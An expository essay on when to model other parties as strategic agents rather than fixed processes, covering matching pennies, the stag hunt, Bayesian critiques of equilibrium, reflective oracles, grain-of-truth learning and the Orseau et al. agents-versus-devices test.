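# When to model something as a strategic agent and when as a fixed object

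## Uncertainty about nature and uncertainty about other players

A decision usually depends on what will happen around the person making it, and some of those events depend in turn on what that person plans to do. Tomorrow's weather will be the same whether or not a farmer plans to harvest, but a buyer who has guessed that she must sell by Friday may hold out for a lower price. Decision theory, the study of how a single person should choose under uncertainty, mostly deals with cases like the weather. Game theory, the study of choices that depend on one another, deals with cases like the buyer. The farmer has to work out which case she is in before she can use either theory. She could mistakenly treat a shrewd buyer as if he would not respond to her plans, or treat a storm as if someone had sent it to harm her.

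The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty by where the probabilities come from. In decision theory, they come from outside the decision. Outcomes are "moves of nature", and the chooser asks what she can do given what is likely to happen. In game theory, the likelihood of an outcome depends on how the other players will reason, including what they believe she will do, so her plans can change the probabilities she based them on.

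### Crusoe's data and other people's

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used Robinson Crusoe to draw this contrast in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that gave game theory its first general mathematical form. Alone on his island, Crusoe must combine his goods to satisfy his wants as fully as possible. This is an ordinary maximum problem, in which he looks for the values of the variables he controls that make a single quantity as large as possible. Having many goods makes the calculation longer, but the difficulty is only technical. Rain doesn't change the problem in principle either. Crusoe can't control it, but it follows fixed statistical laws, so he can assign a probability to each amount of rain and choose the planting with the best expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The book calls all of Crusoe's data "dead"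 because none of them reflects another person's will.

In a market, Crusoe's result would depend on what other people do as well as on what he does. Each person there tries to maximise a quantity while controlling only some of the variables that determine it, and von Neumann and Morgenstern held that this is not a maximum problem. They called the variables that other people control "alien", and said that a trader cannot use statistical assumptions to deal with them, as Crusoe does with rain. The other people also follow rational principles, so each person's actions depend on what he expects the others to do. Adding a second person to the island therefore changes the kind of problem Crusoe has, while adding more goods would only make his calculation longer.

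The argument behind that denial does not fully support it. It shows only that a probability assigned to other people's behaviour without considering their reasoning may stop being accurate once somebody acts on it. Some Bayesian decision theorists think the distinction is unnecessary, because well-chosen probabilities over the others' acts would be enough.

There is also an exception when a market has very many participants. The influence of each may become negligible, so that each again faces fixed conditions, as Crusoe does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes perfect competition as a case where every trader can treat the rest as passive features of the environment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern regarded this as a hope that nobody had yet proved. Traders can form cartels and unions, which leaves a few large coalitions facing one another instead of thousands of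 individuals. Still, the exception shows that people don't always need to be modeled as strategic agents. A shopper may treat the other ten thousand shoppers as she treats the weather, even though they have goals, because nothing she plans will change what they do.

### Four grades, at one river

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a choice parametric when the chooser acts on a passive world, and non-parametric when she acts on other agents who try to anticipate her. To kick a rock down a hill, she need only consider its mass, the slope and her own foot, but to kick a person down the hill she should also hide her plan. With two small additions, the entry's longer example of a river with three bridges can illustrate all four grades of responsiveness that matter here.

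One bridge is safe. Another lies under a cliff from which rocks sometimes fall, and a traveller who has watched it for a while estimates a 10% chance of death there. The rocks are a fixed process because their behaviour does not depend on her choices. They fall just as often whether she is careful, careless or at home.

The third bridge has cobras, and the traveller puts its danger at 20%. The encyclopedia groups the cobras with the rocks, which does no harm for ranking the bridges. But suppose the cobras strike at heavy footsteps and ignore light ones. They are then a reactive process, which responds to an act by a fixed rule without weighing outcomes, as a thermostat does when somebody opens a window. The traveller now needs two probabilities for this bridge, one for walking heavily and one for walking lightly. She can still learn both by watching, because the cobras do not hide their habits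 from someone studying them.

In the next case, a friend with a horse is on the far bank. He wants to meet the traveller, but they have not agreed on a bridge. Each chooses a bridge by predicting which one the other will choose. The friend is a strategic agent, meaning that he chooses his behaviour based on his own goals and what he expects others to do.

If the encyclopedia's armed pursuer takes the friend's place, the traveller faces an opponent, meaning a strategic agent whose goals conflict with hers. He will shoot her if he has picked the bridge she crosses and will lose her otherwise. She considers the safe bridge but realizes he will expect that, so she considers the one with the rocks, realizes he will expect that too, and so on without end.

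The friend and the pursuer reason the same way, since both try to work out which bridge she will take. Only their goals differ, so strategic thinking doesn't in itself make an agent hostile. Most dealings between people mix shared and competing interests. *Multiagent Framework*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of two neighbouring shops whose owners both want a clean and inviting street, compete for the same customers, and may not care about the details of each other's premises.

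The cobras and the friend both respond to the traveller, but the cobras respond to her act, while the friend and the pursuer respond to her policy, the rule for what she does in each situation, or at least to their estimate of it. Suppose she crosses under the cliff today, either because she always crosses there or because she threw a die this morning to pick her route. The reason makes no difference to the rocks and cobras, but it matters a great deal to the pursuer, who can lie in wait for her if she always crosses there but not if she throws a die. He can also respond before she acts, whereas a reflex can only come afterward.

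The pursuer can respond to the traveller's policy only if he has some information about it. He must have watched earlier crossings or know enough about her situation to reconstruct her reasoning. Order in time matters less than this information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two firms can settle their marketing campaigns months apart and still be moving simultaneously in the strategic sense, so long as neither knows what the other has decided. A pursuer who did not know the traveller existed would be as fixed for her purposes as the cliff.

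### Matching pennies

A small game called matching pennies can illustrate this with numbers. One player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and the other guesses which. The guesser wins 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong. When a player chose the hidden side, that player gains whatever the guesser loses and loses whatever she gains, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose first that a tossed coin replaces the second player and lands heads 70% of the time. Always guessing heads then has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 a round. Always guessing tails loses 0.4 on average, and guessing at random, half heads and half tails, earns 0. More generally, if the coin lands heads with probability p and the guesser says heads with probability q, her expected winnings are (2p − 1)(2q − 1). With p fixed at 0.7, this is 0.4 × (2q − 1), which increases with q. Her best response, the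 choice that yields the most given what the other side does, is therefore to always guess heads (q = 1). Saying heads 70% of the time, to match the coin, earns only 0.16.

Now a person who notices habits hides the coin. After a few rounds of "heads", he turns up tails every time, and the guesser loses 1 a round. The 0.4 was a true average for the coin, and her policy has not changed, but p was a constant and now depends on q. He moves to whichever side she guesses less often, so her expected winnings against a player who has fully worked out her policy are −|2q − 1|. This is 0 at q = ½ and negative otherwise.

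Random guessing is therefore her maximin choice, meaning the option whose worst-case average winnings are highest. Every predictable bias has a worst case below 0, while an even mixture has a worst case of exactly 0 because it wins half the time whatever the other player does. By the same argument, he should hide heads and tails equally often. When both do so, neither can gain by changing alone, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this pair of policies as the equilibrium of the game. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. Against an opponent who randomises evenly, always guessing heads also earns an average of 0, so it is just as much a best response. The guesser keeps to the even mixture because the hider could exploit any other policy.

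The same method solves the river problem, which involves both nature and an opponent. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the risk of dying is still 10% from the rocks and 20% from the cobras. With nobody in pursuit, the traveller always takes the safe bridge. With the pursuer waiting across the water, she has to spread her crossings so that he does equally well at any bridge, which means taking the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%. She uses the cobra bridge most because the cobras already make it dangerous, so the pursuer gains less by guarding it, and in equilibrium he waits there only about a quarter of the time. Her chance of survival is just under 60%. She found the probabilities for the rocks and cobras by watching and entered them as fixed numbers, but she could not have found the pursuer's probabilities that way, because they had to be calculated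 together with hers.

### The miss and the false alarm

The guesser can mistake the player for a coin or the coin for a player. The table gives her average winnings per round.

| Guesser's policy | Coin that lands heads 70% of the time | Player who notices habits |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess heads | 0.4 | −1 |
| Guess at random | 0 | 0 |

A miss is treating a strategic agent as a fixed process. The guesser who takes the player for a coin keeps saying "heads" and loses 1 a round, while guessing at random would have lost her nothing. A false alarm is treating a fixed process, or a harmless agent, as an opponent. The guesser who suspects that an adversary controls the tossed coin guesses at random and earns nothing, when she could have earned 0.4 a round.

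The miss costs more than the false alarm in this table, as it would with any coin that sometimes lands tails, but the size of the gap depends on the coin. Against a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, the false alarm costs 0.98 a round, nearly as much as the miss. The false alarm is also harder to notice. A guesser who has committed a miss sees her losses pile up, while one who has raised a false alarm breaks even, exactly as she expected to against a competent opponent. She would have to look at the record of the coin's flips to find her mistake, because she can't see it in her winnings.

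Wrongly treating a person as an opponent can do just as much harm. If the hider is instead a friend who also wins 1 whenever the guess is right, the two can settle on heads and win every round. If the guesser takes him for an opponent and randomises, she averages 0 whatever he does, a full point less per round. The forum post *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* defends playing safe by arguing that a player who is sure her opponent is rational and will foresee her policy can expect no more than the game's guaranteed value. The cautious policy secures that value, so no other policy can beat it. This reasoning fails when the other player is not trying to minimise her reward, and the post explicitly excludes games that are not zero-sum and games with more than two players.

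The stag hunt, another standard example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that both mistakes are possible even when the partner wishes nobody harm. Two hunters have lost sight of each other. If both go on after the stag, each gets 2. A hunter who turns aside for a hare gets 1 for certain, and one who pursues the stag alone gets 0. Maximin recommends the hare, since its worst outcome is 1 and the stag's is 0. If both hunters follow that advice, both have raised a false alarm, and each gets half of what they could have had. The miss, which is less obvious, occurs when a hunter treats her partner as a coin with some fixed probability of going for the stag. She will reasonably hunt the stag whenever she puts that probability above one half, but she does not consider that she might raise it. The encyclopedia notes that talking beforehand can let the hunters reassure each other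 even when neither can bind herself to a promise. A hunter who makes this mistake with a friendly partner loses that kind of gain, and the loss is easy to overlook because nobody has attacked.

### What counts as part of nature

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines "nature" as a special agent that has no preferences and does not act strategically; it just acts, perhaps at random. Any agent that does not act strategically counts as part of nature, as the weather does. A strategic agent should not treat other strategic agents as part of nature, and should stay open to coordination, cooperation and perhaps negotiation with them. Decisions where the only uncertainty is about nature have an older name, "games against nature", which Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, called a "rather unfortunate phrase". The name wrongly suggests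 that nature is an opponent.

Under this convention, the cobras and the thermostat belong to nature even though they respond to what people do. This causes no problem as long as the decision-maker assigns probabilities to the results of each act separately. The rule linking her acts to their results does not depend on her intentions, so she can maximise expected value as Crusoe does with the rain.

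The textbook defines acting strategically more loosely than the river example suggested. An agent acts strategically if it decides what to do based on its goals or utilities, so even Crusoe alone on his island would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more useful criterion for telling players from nature, which is that a game exists where at least one agent can do best only by anticipating how others will respond. It adds that the anticipation need not be conscious, and that natural, cultural or market selection can build it into behaviour, so a firm or a bee may count as a player.

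The ban on treating strategic agents as nature is too strict without exceptions. *Number of Agents*, a section in an earlier edition of the same textbook, is more lenient and allows a decision-maker to reason as if she were alone when the other agents will not change what they do because of her action. The ten thousand shoppers meet this condition, and so does a rival who has already made an irrevocable choice without knowing her plans, provided that she knows what he chose.

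In a harder case of the opposite kind, a machine plays matching pennies by counting the guesser's past calls and hiding the side she has called less often. It follows a fixed rule and doesn't weigh outcomes, so by definition it is a reactive process and a part of nature, and formal tests of agency might well classify it the same way. Yet a guesser who always says "heads" loses 1 a round to it, just as she would to a person. If she models nature as a table of responses to single acts, she makes what amounts to a miss, even though the machine has no goals. To model the machine correctly, she must include its memory and evaluate whole sequences of guesses. She can then do far better than break even, because the rule is simple enough for her to work out which side the machine will hide next.

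## Whether a rational agent needs two kinds of model

The guesser can beat the counting machine without game theory, using only an accurate description of the machine, and some Bayesians hold that the same is true of human opponents. A Bayesian here is someone who assigns a probability to everything that affects the outcome, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the act with the highest expected value. She would treat both the falling rocks and the armed pursuer as uncertain events, so she would need only one kind of model.

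### The case for a single kind of model

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, defended this view against the game theory of their day. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* reports their argument that no standard of Bayesian rationality prescribes which probabilities a player should give to the choices of others. Whether the others are rational, whether they think she is, and what they want are all empirical questions. She should use whatever evidence she has about how they have behaved and how they are likely to behave now. Players who all do this can be rational and still fail to reach the equilibrium defined earlier, known as a Nash equilibrium.

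Suppose the guesser plays one round of matching pennies against a hider she has watched in other games, and she gives heads a 60% chance. Calling heads is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to her, and a random call is worth 0. In equilibrium the hider shows heads half the time, but Kadane and Larkey treat this as a forecast about him, and she has evidence against it. If she suspected that he could foresee her call, she would already have given heads a lower chance.

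Kadane and Larkey pointed out that, on this approach, it matters little how many players a game has or whether it is zero-sum. Whether the players meet once or many times matters more than in conventional theory, which makes sense if the evidence comes from repeated meetings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* similarly recommends that researchers studying bargaining between AI systems switch to asking what beliefs the bargainers would plausibly hold about each other.

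The argument assumes that another person's choice can be an uncertain event like any other. Leonard Savage's axioms, the usual foundation for subjective probability, do not quite allow this. Sugden (1991), in a survey of rational choice theory, explains that Savage designed them for problems in which events are independent of the available acts. But describing the event "the hider turns up tails in this game" requires mentioning the game, which includes the guesser's own options.

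Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* describes a practical side of this difficulty. To discover someone's probabilities, an observer offers her different choices and watches what she picks. Changing her options doesn't affect the rain, but it may affect what the hider does. If he learns that she now wins more for correctly calling heads, he may expect her to call heads more often and hide tails instead. Pierpaolo Battigalli suggested imagining an exact copy of the guesser, who bets on what the hider will do but cannot affect anyone else's results. The hider has no reason to react to the copy's bets, so the observer can vary them freely and infer the copy's probabilities, which are also the guesser's.

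With that correction, the assumption holds as long as the guesser treats the hider's whole strategy as the uncertain event, including any rule he uses to respond to her habits. The guesser who kept calling heads against a person who noticed habits went wrong by leaving such strategies out of her list of possibilities, not by using probabilities.

### How far rationality constrains belief

In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1982) replied that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring information. He argued that if the players are rational and expect each other to be, a player's beliefs about the others should reflect that. He added that equilibrium theory can help a player form reasonable expectations even when she doubts that the others are completely rational.

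A small change to matching pennies illustrates his point. Suppose the organiser announces a fine of 3 for hiding heads. The hider can win at most 1 a round, so heads leaves him with −2 at best, while tails never costs him more than 1. A guesser who relies on her old record will still expect heads 60% of the time, but one who knows the hider is rational will switch to guessing tails before she has seen a round under the new rule. Kadane and Larkey can accept this, since the fine is evidence too, but they deny that rationality settles the probabilities in general.

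In the ordinary game, common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule out any strategy. It means that the players are rational, know that they are, know that they know it, and so on without end. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce showed separately that this condition allows any strategy that an endless chain of such beliefs could support. The guesser may call heads because she expects the hider to choose heads. He might hide heads because he expects her to call tails, and she might call tails because she expects him to hide tails. He might hide tails because he expects her to call heads, and the chain begins again. Sugden applied a chain like this to a version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs and found that every strategy is allowed there too.

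Harsanyi's side needs a further premise to get from rationality to equilibrium. One candidate is that every game has a uniquely rational solution. If it does, each player can work out what the other must do and respond to it, so the solution has to be an equilibrium. But in matching pennies that solution is an even mixture of heads and tails, and no belief makes mixing evenly the only rational choice. Whatever the guesser expects, there is one side the guesser could always call and do at least as well.

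In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) avoided this problem by interpreting the mixture as a belief. "Heads with probability ½" then describes the guesser's uncertainty about the hider, who need not toss a coin. Aumann proved that the outcome is a correlated equilibrium if it is common knowledge that the players maximise expected utility and they share a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have learned different things. In a correlated equilibrium, each player acts on a private signal, the signals may be related, and no player can expect to gain by switching to a different action after seeing their signal.

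Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, illustrates the theorem with a game in which Ann and Bob can each give way or stand firm. If both give way, each gets 4. If only one stands firm, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both stand firm, they get nothing. A signal selects "both give way", "only Ann stands firm" or "only Bob stands firm" with equal probability, and each player learns only his or her own part. When Ann's part is to give way, Bob is equally likely to do either, and she expects 2.5 whatever she does. When her part is to stand firm, she knows Bob will give way, so following the signal earns her 5 instead of 4. Bob is in the same position, and they average 3⅓ each. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, they average only 2.5.

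The weakest part of the argument is its requirement that both players agree on those one-in-three chances. Aumann held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Sugden replied that evidence may leave several sets of beliefs equally reasonable, as Savage himself thought, and that assuming otherwise is as much an act of faith as assuming that every game has a unique solution. Hédoin likewise considers Aumann's defence of the common prior purely formal.

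Sugden also thought that this harms the Bayesian side. A meteorologist can explain how she used climate records, pressure readings and a theory of the weather to reach her probability of rain in Norwich ten days from now. A player who knows only that her opponent is perfectly rational has no comparable way to reach a probability. Her opponent's choice depends on the probabilities he assigns to her choices, which depend on the probabilities he thinks she assigns to his, and so on without end, so she has nowhere to start. Sugden concluded that common knowledge of rationality is incoherent in games like matching pennies, because it requires players to form probabilities but gives them no way to do so.

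His other example is a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. If A stops at once, both get 0. If A continues and B stops, A gets −1 and B gets 10. If both continue, A can stop, which gives each of them 9, or continue once more, which gives him 8 and B 19. A rational A would stop at the last step, so a rational B would stop just before it, so A should stop immediately. If A continued anyway, B would have to drop some part of the theory that ruled out his move, and she might reasonably decide that he is irrational. She does better by continuing if she thinks the chance that he will continue at the last step is above 10%. To decide whether to stop, A therefore needs to know how B would explain his continuing, and he can't work that out from common knowledge of rationality.

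Kadane and Larkey have the stronger argument about the rule of choice, since an agent can use the same rule for rocks and rivals. Harsanyi is right about part of what goes into that rule, because a good forecast of a person often has to include what he wants, what he knows and what he expects the agent to do. The agent then has to model someone who may be modelling her, and it is not obvious that such a model can exist.

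### Two programs that predict each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows what goes wrong when each player models the rest of the world as a computer program. Suppose both players of matching pennies are deterministic programs with unlimited time and memory, each has a full copy of the other's code, and each predicts the other correctly.

If the guesser's program calls heads, the hider's program predicts this and hides tails. The guesser's program then predicts tails and calls tails, which contradicts the assumption that it calls heads. Assuming that it calls tails leads to the same contradiction with the sides swapped. A deterministic program has to call one side, so the two players cannot both predict correctly. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It refutes a supposed perfect predictor by building something that consults the prediction and does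 the opposite.

If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's code, her program will start running his, which will start running hers, and neither will ever reach a decision. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, observed that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game. Even a hypothetical device that reveals whether any ordinary program will stop wouldn't solve the problem, because a player who had it could predict ordinary programs but not, in general, an opponent with the same device.

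The counting machine from the earlier game doesn't cause this contradiction, which appears only when each side is predicting the other, because the machine never predicts the guesser. The contradiction is awkward for the Bayesian, who is supposed to work out what each of her acts would lead to in every world she thinks possible. Classical game theory avoids it by using two kinds of thing in its models, listing the players separately from the world they act in, and letting the players choose probabilities over acts.

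### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues removed the contradiction by limiting what one program can find out about another. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that any program may consult, including the programs it answers questions about. Each query is whether a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, outputs 1 with probability greater than a fraction p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

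A program built to contradict the oracle shows why some answers have to be random. The program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If that were more than ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so x would be 1 and the program would never output 1. If it were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and the program would always output 1. Only x = ½ is consistent, so the oracle answers yes and no with equal probability, which is allowed because the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly ½. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can satisfy these conditions for all queries at once.

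An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. Its model of the world is a program that gives the outcome of each act, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From this it builds an imaginary coin that lands 1 with probability

(utility of act 1 − utility of act 0 + 1) / 2,

and asks the oracle whether this is more than ½. The answer is yes when act 1 is better and no when act 0 is better, so the agent simply does what the answer indicates. If act 0 earns $20 and act 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, the coin lands 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle says no, and the agent takes the $20.

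The procedure is the same whether the world program describes rocks, cobras or another agent that consults the same oracle, and the agent using it needs no separate list of players. In matching pennies, let a win count as 1 and a loss as 0, and let h be the probability that the hider turns up heads. The guesser's expected score is h if she calls heads and 1 − h if she calls tails, so her coin's probability is (h − (1 − h) + 1)/2 = h. She is in effect asking whether the hider is more likely to choose heads. If g is the probability that she calls heads, the same calculation gives the hider's coin a probability of 1 − g, so he is asking whether she is more likely to call tails.

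| Probability that he hides heads | Her call | His reply | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than ½ | Always heads | Always tails | No |
| Less than ½ | Always tails | Always heads | No |
| Exactly ½ | Either, as the oracle answers | Heads half the time, if g = ½ | Yes, if g = ½ |

In the last row g must also be ½, because otherwise he would always choose the same side. Both players therefore behave as they do in equilibrium, although neither has decided to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to questions that lie exactly on the line. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, for any number of players, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium has some oracle that produces it.

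Their proof shows that a single kind of model can cover both fixed objects and rivals, even rivals who model the modeller. But the oracle also coordinates the players, which no player could do alone. In the stag hunt, an oracle that leads both hunters to pursue the stag is consistent, and so is one that leads both to pursue hares. The oracle they consult therefore determines which animal they hunt, a question Kadane and Larkey regarded as empirical.

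### A grain of truth

Players seldom have each other's code and mostly have to learn from what the others do. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which Bayesian learning eventually brings play close to an approximate equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing policy. The players repeat one game forever, see all the moves, know their own payoffs and always play a best response to their beliefs. Their beliefs also contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the others' actual policies some positive probability, however small. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) sets out the result and its later history.

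Without the grain of truth, more data may not help. Suppose the guesser believes that the hider is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. She calls whichever side has come up more often, and heads when the counts are level. A hider who knows this can beat her every round by alternating tails and heads, starting with tails. Her estimate of the bias settles near ½, so she keeps expecting to break even while she loses 1 a round. The pattern is simple, but she can never learn it because every hypothesis she holds treats the rounds as independent tosses.

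A small set of policies that avoids this is easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Kalai and Lehrer considered policies that cooperate until a chosen round and then defect permanently, or that cooperate forever. Under all of these policies, a player also defects permanently once anyone has defected. A player who believes that her partner follows one of them has a best response in the same set. After any defection, she expects him to keep defecting, so she defects too. If she expects him to start defecting at round 10, she may start at round 9. Each player's beliefs therefore allow for what a rational partner would do, but only because the set is narrow and both players already know which game they are playing.

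Larger sets of policies cause problems. If the guesser considers every policy that an ordinary program could carry out, no ordinary program can average over them all, partly because no program can tell in general which others will run forever. Her best response may then lie outside the set, in which case a hider who considers only that set has given her actual policy zero probability. Including every mathematically possible policy also fails, because there are too many to put a useful prior on.

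In 1997 John Nachbar proved that the problem goes beyond computability. Roughly, in a wide range of repeated games, if the players' beliefs let them learn to predict sets of policies that are rich enough and similar enough to each other, their best responses cannot all belong to those sets. Matching pennies illustrates the result, which extends the diagonal argument over many rounds. A Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't randomise. If two players both used such policies and both learned to predict the other, each would eventually win nearly every round, which is impossible because only one of them can win each time.

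Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to overcome this problem in 2016. Their set contains every policy that a program with access to a common reflective oracle can carry out. It also contains a weighted average of all those policies and a best response to that average. In matching pennies, the oracle breaks ties at random, so the players can learn each other's probabilities without being able to predict each move.

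The 2016 paper dealt mainly with games whose rules the players don't know. Purely Bayesian players can get stuck in such games, because a player who thinks an untried act might be disastrous never tries it and never finds out. To avoid this, the paper used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper did not correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one for purely Bayesian players in a known repeated game, and show that suitable policies are limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of approximations that converge to the right answer.

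### What the results leave out

Limit-computability is a weak guarantee for an agent with a deadline, because when the agent has to act, it cannot tell how close the program's current approximation is to the right answer. Fallenstein and colleagues state that real agents must reason with finite resources. They offer the oracle as an idealisation that might help to separate the effects of limited computation from those of being part of the world one is modelling.

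The convergence results don't establish how long learning takes, either. If the guesser gives the hider's true policy a starting weight of one in a million, and that policy predicts every move while a fair coin predicts half of them, the policy needs about twenty rounds to become as probable as the coin. But a hider can imitate a fair coin for a thousand rounds before he begins to exploit her. During those rounds she gets almost no evidence that he will change, and a grain of truth in her beliefs does not protect her when the exploitation starts.

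Real opponents have no common oracle to consult, and they may differ in computing power. A player with much less of it than her rival may be unable to run any hypothesis that reproduces his policy, and modelling his model of her quickly comes to require a lot of computation. She has to decide which hypotheses are worth the computation, and if she leaves out the ones that contain a reasoner, she is in effect treating him as a fixed process. So although the Bayesian argument removed the distinction between agents and fixed objects from the theory of choice, she still has to decide in practice which things around her are worth modelling as reasoners.

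## Tests of whether a thing is an agent

A decision-maker might want to know which of the things around her are agents before deciding how closely to model them. Researchers have proposed several formal tests, which disagree about some ordinary objects. One compares whether goals or rules better explain a record of the thing's past behaviour. Another requires an experiment that changes the consequences of the thing's actions, and a third changes only what other people stand to gain.

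Five cases show the differences: a stone falling to the ground, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, a thermostat that turns on a heater whenever the room gets cold, a program choosing Go moves after it has stopped learning, and a shopkeeper setting his prices.

### Goals against rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can explain the same thing in more than one way. In the physical stance, an observer predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between these stances into a calculation. They call a system a device when the observer describes it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an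 agent when she describes it by what it optimises. Every system can be described in both ways, so they compare how well each way works.

Three of Dennett's examples show how describing a thing by its mechanism compares with describing it by a goal. Newton's laws predict a thrown stone's path directly, while an observer who thinks the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The third example, a Go program, is the policy network of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which can play well even without searching ahead. Its rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal description, "it wants to win at Go",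 is very short. A purely reactive thing can therefore be a strong candidate for the intentional stance.

To do the calculation, the observer lists the devices she thinks possible and gives each a prior weight. Each device assigns some probability to the outputs she has seen, given the inputs, and the weighted average of these probabilities is the device mixture:

M_d = Σ (weight of device d) × P(outputs | inputs, d).

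The agent mixture, M_g, is the same kind of average over agents, each of which has a goal and mostly acts as that goal requires. If she thinks at the start that the system is equally likely to be either, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The agents in the mixture can make mistakes. Each takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1. If each step has one best action and the system takes it T times in a row, the probability of those steps under the right goal is the average of (1 − ε)^T, which is 1/(T + 1). For 24 steps, that is 1/25. If the system chose at random among four actions, the same 24 steps would have a probability of less than one in 10¹⁴.

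### The triangle and the balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture contains tables that give a move for each of 24 contexts, where a context is the triangle's last move combined with the kind of cell in front of it. Devices may also occasionally depart from their tables.

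The experimenters chose the triangle's paths. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave the path. Lower scores are better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the lower-scoring mixture by about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
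| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

Moving in circles gives a device a good score because it uses few contexts. In the formula for this grid, a context that comes up n times and always leads to the same move contributes a factor of 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)). A loop of four moves, repeated six times, uses four contexts six times each, which gives a score of about 17.7, where lower is better. None of the balloons explains the loop, and the agent score is worse than the 34.7 that blind guessing would get over 25 steps.

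The detour to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's path because the balloon is hard to reach. The odds in favour of an agent are nearly 100,000 to 1 for this path, compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct path to the magenta balloon. How strongly the test favours an agent depends on the length of the record as well as on how rational the behaviour is.

For the path with two destinations, the calculation allowed the agent to change its goal, with a probability that shrinks as the path gets longer. If the agent can't change its goal, its score is 92.14, far worse than the device score. Allowing goal changes also helps identify the shopkeeper as an agent, since people often change their minds partway and he would otherwise look like a complicated machine.

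On the random path, both mixtures did slightly worse than blind guessing, which scores 138.6, yet the device mixture still received a probability of 0.92. That probability only compares the two mixtures with each other, so an observer can be fairly sure that something is a device without having a useful rule for predicting it.

The calculation agrees with the labels the experimenters had in mind for these six paths. That doesn't show how often it would be wrong about paths nobody designed, and Orseau and colleagues left open how well it matches human judgement. The list of goals was also very short. Someone might say that the triangle following the walls wants to avoid them, but the agent mixture didn't include that goal.

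The rock in the pipe shows how much the lists matter. Suppose the rock has two possible moves, staying and shifting, and blocking the pipe is the only goal on the list. After T steps, the rule "stay" and the goal "block the pipe" each give its behaviour a probability of 1/(T + 1), so the probability that the rock is an agent remains ½ however long the observer watches. If she also records whether the water is low, medium or high, and sees each level ten times, a table with a separate entry for each level gives the behaviour a probability of 1/11³, or 1/1331. The goal still gives it 1/31, so the probability that the rock is an agent rises to 0.98. Adding a rule that ignores the water level would remove most of the difference.

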